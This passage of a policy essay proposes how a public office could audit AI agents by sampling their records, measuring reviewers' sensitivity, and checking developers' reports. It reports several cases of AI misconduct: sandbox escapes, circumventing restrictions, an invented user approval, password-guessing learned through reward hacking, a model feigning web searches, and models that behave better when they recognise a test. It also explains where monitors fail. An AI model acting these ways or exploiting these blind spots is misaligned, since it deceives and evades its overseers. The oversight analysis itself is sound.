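The list of systems has to include models that only the developer's staff use. In July 2026 OpenAI described problems it had seen with an unreleased model in internal use. A list of products on sale would have left that model out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an employee who said the company had taken a well-loved system down for further testing, even though this slowed its own work somewhat.

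*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that developers set up an internal board to oversee advanced AI systems. The board could review each day's use, audit who has access and with what permissions, and get regular updates on what the systems can do and what staff have started using them for. It could also share selected information with outsiders. A public office could start from the board's files, but these would have gaps wherever staff had not informed the board.

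The office could find gaps in the list by comparing it with records that people keep for other purposes, such as access permissions and the allocation of computing power. A model that staff forgot to list still uses computing power, so it may appear in those records. GAO had no comparable check on the US tax service's list, which is partly why it couldn't say how many AI tools were missing.

### Keeping the records

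A reviewer would need a record of each whole task: the instructions, the model's output and any written reasoning, every action it took with a tool, and any approval a person gave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, points out that an agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls. A reviewer who saw only the last message might read an accurate summary of the work and miss a forbidden step in the middle. If one agent starts others, their records should be kept together.

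Developers would also have to keep records long enough for someone to return to them. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner testing Fable 5.1 saw the model read files outside its isolated test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner then searched for earlier cases and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test without anyone noticing. A single complaint sometimes leads an ombudsman to others in the same way, but the partner could find the earlier case only because the older records still existed.

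These records can contain people's medical worries, business plans and private arguments, so privacy is a serious objection to keeping and reading them. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software removed identifying information first, and the researchers published only totals and statistical comparisons. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business customers, employees, the coding agent, other companies' software built on the models, and conversations with attached files.

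Most of those exclusions protect somebody, but they also narrow what the results cover. A low rate of misconduct in the remaining chats would be weak evidence of how an agent with access to a company's accounts behaves. If the law let a public office sample the excluded records, the office could protect them as health auditors protect patients' files, for example by using trained reviewers and secure premises and publishing only totals.

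An outsider could also use public data to learn something useful about chatbots without seeing anybody's private messages. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to their release. The OpenAI researchers had three newer models each write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations, and used the results to estimate how often the models would misbehave in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. But the experiment didn't test agents, and old chats are unlikely to contain the situations that agents now face.

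### When the reviewer can miss things

The calculation for random samples so far assumes that an expert recognises every error in the sample. That assumption is much less safe for an agent's misconduct, because the evidence may be one line in a long record. Williams and colleagues separate the problem of having enough records from the problem of having a sensitive enough method to find misbehaviour in them.

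Let p be the share of records that contain misconduct, and s the chance that a reviewer recognises a case on reading the record. A randomly chosen record then produces a finding with probability p × s. In a sample of n records, the chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − ps)^n.

If misconduct occurs in one record in 100,000 and the reviewer recognises half of the cases, each record reviewed has a one in 200,000 chance of leading to a detection. The office would need to review about 600,000 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Halving the share of cases the reviewer recognises doubles the number of records needed.

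| Chance of recognising a case (s) | Records needed if p is 1 in 100,000 | Highest plausible rate if 600,000 records show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 300,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.5 | about 600,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | about 3 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.01 | about 30 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no limit |

The last column uses the same 95% standard and shows that a clean result means little by itself. An office that examined 600,000 records and found nothing may have checked a very well-behaved system, or its reviewers may not know what to look for. If s is zero for some kind of misconduct, the review would find none of it even if every record contained it.

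The same caution applies to developers' published rates. Anthropic reported that its monitoring found Fable 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, usually to finish something the user had asked for. That figure estimates ps, the rate of recognised misconduct. If the monitoring software caught half the cases, the true rate would be twice as high.

An office can measure s by adding known cases, which could come from past incidents, to the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers found 45 out of 50 planted cases, the estimate of s would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists similar tests of the company's monitoring system, using recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

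That estimate would hold only for misconduct similar to the planted cases, and nobody can plant a kind of misconduct they haven't thought of. The OpenAI researchers had one real example of a behaviour that nobody had been tracking before GPT-5.1's release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later ran their automated audit on simulated conversations and found that it would have revealed this behaviour. They called this limited evidence of sensitivity because it rested on one fairly common behaviour.

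### Looking harder where the risk is higher

Reviewers who check a purely random sample spend most of their effort on uneventful records. Suppose an agent performs 100 million tasks in a year and commits misconduct in 1,000 of them. A safety check blocks an attempted action in one million of the tasks, and half of the misconduct occurs in these. The misconduct rate in this group is one in 2,000, so a reviewer who recognises half of the cases needs only about 12,000 records from the group for a 95% chance of finding one.

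The other 500 cases are spread over 99 million tasks, or about one in 198,000. An office that looked only at blocked actions would never see them, so it should draw part of its sample at random from all tasks, in case its theory about where misconduct occurs is wrong. It can still estimate an overall rate by weighting the records, as the inspector general for health did with insurers' refusals.

Risk-weighting matters most for catastrophes. The OpenAI researchers give the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it, and a reviewer might still miss it. They suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the bias afterwards. They also warn that a new ability can create a danger that doesn't appear in any old conversation, which no weighting of the old records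 would find.

### AI-assisted review

A standing body could check AI systems by sample even if that meant going through 600,000 long records, because AI can do the first reading. At 20 minutes per record, people would need 200,000 hours to read them all, or well over a hundred years of one person's working time.

Suppose an AI reviewer flags half of the real cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other records. A sample of 600,000 records would contain about six real cases. The AI would flag three of them, along with about 600 harmless records. A person could read all 603 in about five weeks. This also helps protect privacy, because people would see only about one record in 1,000. But the readers might dismiss a real case, so s has to cover both stages. If they recognised 90% of the real cases that the AI flagged, s would fall from 0.5 to 0.45.

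Human reviewers could also check some of the records that the AI did not flag, but they would learn little about rare misconduct. The 599,397 unflagged records would contain about three missed cases, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.5% chance of including one. Reviewers could measure what the AI misses with much less work by using planted cases.

The bigger worry is that an AI reviewer may miss a system's errors because it makes the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or model family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that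 trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as people rely on them more.

Using several reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Two reviewers who each independently recognise half of the cases will together recognise 75%, and the sample needed for a 95% chance falls from 600,000 to 400,000. If both miss exactly the same half, the second reviewer adds nothing, but their agreement would still look like confirmation.

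It is unclear how much an office would gain by buying its second AI reviewer from another company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges' errors were about as closely related across companies as within the same company. Switching to another type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of that other kind. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. These experiments concerned answers, preferences and scores, so the overlap could be larger or smaller when AI reviewers look for misconduct in an agent's records.

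An AI reviewer may also be too lenient towards related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded records slightly more generously when told that a Claude model had produced them. In its main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, the company used an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, to conduct the investigations and judge the results. An outside office could hide the name of the model under review and use AI reviewers from several companies. Above all, it should compare each AI reviewer's verdicts with those that people have carefully reached on the same cases.

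Some checks don't need an AI's judgement. In the case of the invented approval, ordinary software could search the user's messages for the words the model attributed to the user. If the words weren't there, a person could investigate. Such a check finds only the kind of misconduct it was written to find, but it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. It also relies on a record the agent didn't write, as auditors did when they used hospital bills to find falls that nursing homes had not reported.

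Other kinds of misconduct are harder to check against outside facts. The OpenAI researchers note that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. They think this generally works today but could fail if future models reason less legibly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what its reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. An office that relied on written reasoning would therefore have to measure s again for every major new model.

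### Sending test reports

A sample won't find everything, so the office also needs to know whether people's reports reach somebody who can act on them. Users may never notice an agent's misconduct, but engineers, business customers and outside testers sometimes do. Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, had caught the recent incidents involving its models, including cases from cybersecurity testing.

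The office could send invented reports through each channel, as New York's auditors did with their calls to 311. One might appear to come from an employee who had seen an agent exceed its permissions, and another from a customer who had found an unexplained change to a file. The office would record whether each report reached the right team, how long that took, and whether anyone connected it with the model and version involved. A senior manager would have to know about the exercise to stop staff from shutting down a working system over an invented incident.

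If the office sent 12 test reports and all of them arrived, it could be 95% confident only that the channel lost fewer than about 22% of such reports. With 60 successful tests, the limit would fall to about 5%. Running 60 tests would still take much less work than reviewing hundreds of thousands of records. But the tests would measure only what happens after someone has noticed a problem and decided to report it.

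### Checking the rules behind the tests

A reviewer who applies the developer's own standard can approve misconduct that the standard rewards, much as testers in Australia approved unlawful benefit cancellations. Anthropic found a comparable fault in its computer-use training, which rewarded models for completing tasks on simulated computers. Some tasks showed a login screen but gave the model no password, in effect rewarding it for guessing one. The company then checked all its simulated computer environments and found that around half encouraged cheating or made it easy.

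The habit carried over to new tasks. In a separate test with login screens, every released Claude model tried to guess the password every time. Anyone measuring the models by the rewards they earned would have seen an improvement.

Anthropic had tested the practice environments before using them, but the older models it tested with couldn't find some of the ways to cheat. It also did not retest older environments after improving its tests. Anthropic's own staff first noticed the problem while reading records by hand during training. The company has since removed the faulty environments from future training until it can improve them.

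An outside office could have found this fault with a small sample. If half of the environments were faulty and the office's experts could recognise the fault, checking five at random would have given them a 97% chance of finding it. The experts would compare what each environment rewarded with what its designers wanted the model to learn. They would have to repeat the check for each new generation of models, because an environment that is sound for one model may not be sound for a more capable one.

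### Comparing what the company says with what it knows

Anthropic tried a form of corroboration on its own system card. It gave Mythos 5 a nearly finished draft of the chapter on the new model's behaviour and access to many of the company's internal discussions, then asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model's published reply described the draft as accurate and unusually candid, but listed some omissions. Staff had grouped one incident with two related observations, which the draft mentioned only in general terms. The draft's list of testing gaps also left out some that staff had identified.

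Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions. It said it needed other organisations' approval to describe the two observations, and considered them less worrying than the incident it had reported. The exercise shows that AI can search a large body of internal discussion for differences from the public report that its readers couldn't see. The exercise is weak evidence that the report was complete, because the company supplied the reviewer, the question and the documents. A public office could use its own reviewer to ask the same question, choose the documents itself, and interview the staff who wrote them.

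The company could still give the office false data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit, one of which dealt with this problem. They varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask it, and how much computing power the auditor had to analyse the results. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical scores and then, layer by layer, the calculations that produced them.

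In one experiment, the auditor had to work out how differently a model treated two groups. More questions and more computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. In another, the auditor had to detect when a developer had replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input, and deeper access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, some access to the internal calculations was important, but deeper access added little.

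The experiments on group treatment and replaced responses used small models that the researchers built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to the largest systems. The results still suggest that an office should decide what it wants to know before demanding access. It may need little more than a large number of records to estimate how often an agent breaks a known rule, but it may need to run the model itself to find out whether the company has altered those records.

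### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a developer or inspector who relied on tests could get a misleadingly good result. Models now routinely recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked copies of GPT-5.2 to read records of its work and judge whether each came from a test or real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

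Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of them. Only about 100 of 10,000 tests would then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If it behaved well in all 10,000, the highest plausible rate of misconduct in real use would be about 3%, rather than the 0.03% you would get by counting every test.

The known effects are milder than that. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, seemed from its internal activity to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. The problem has already kept some information from the public, though. Anthropic said it didn't publish full results from three sets of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was in a test, and the company didn't trust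 the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Telling a model that it is dealing with real users doesn't stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

Reviewing records of real use avoids much of the difficulty of building a test that a model won't recognise. The model did the work for a real user, and the reviewer chose the record afterwards, so the task contained no artificial cues. A standing body with access to these records could learn how a model behaves in ordinary work.

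But it would have to wait until people were using the model, which could be too late if the misconduct is dangerous. The OpenAI researchers' method partly solves this problem. They take a real conversation with an older model, stop it after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

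Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. The researchers didn't want an untested model to alter live systems, so they used a second model to imitate the responses of its tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They then showed a third model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the imitator had the original record, a copy of the code and other aids, the third model wrongly picked the simulated record 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. Without those aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

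Real records have other limits too. A model may behave well in real use because it treats any task as one that somebody might review. That is a good result as long as the reviews continue, but the records can't show what would happen if the reviews stopped. Real records also contain few of the extreme situations that worry people most, because these seldom arise. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that identifying the most concerning behaviours before release was still difficult. An office would need records to measure how a model usually behaves, and tests to explore dangerous situations that the records don't contain.

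### Trade secrets and publication

Developers object that outside reviewers could expose their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues accept that the risk is real, since even sending a model questions can help an outsider copy it or extract some of its training data. But their results also suggest that a company unwilling to show an auditor a model's internal calculations may be able to offer more records or computing power instead, at least where these would let the auditor answer the same question.

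The harder dispute is over what reviewers may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because of concerns about trade secrets. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes developers' influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments as a general problem.

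A public office could reduce the conflict by deciding before a review which figures it will publish. These could include the number of systems on the list, the number of records examined, the share of planted cases reviewers found, the number of misconduct cases found, with an estimated rate, and the systems or records the company withheld. A competitor could not learn how to build a model from these figures. The office could describe serious incidents in general terms and give the full evidence to a legislature or regulator in confidence.

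Developers could also publish forecasts for the office to check. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and finalised their predictions before looking at the real results. Their largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use.

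OpenAI made both the forecast and the measurement in that case. A standing body could keep a copy of the forecast made before a model's release, draw its own sample of real records afterwards, and publish both the forecast and the measured result. It would also need its own reviewers, because a poor forecast would look accurate if the company's AI reviewer missed the same cases before and after release.
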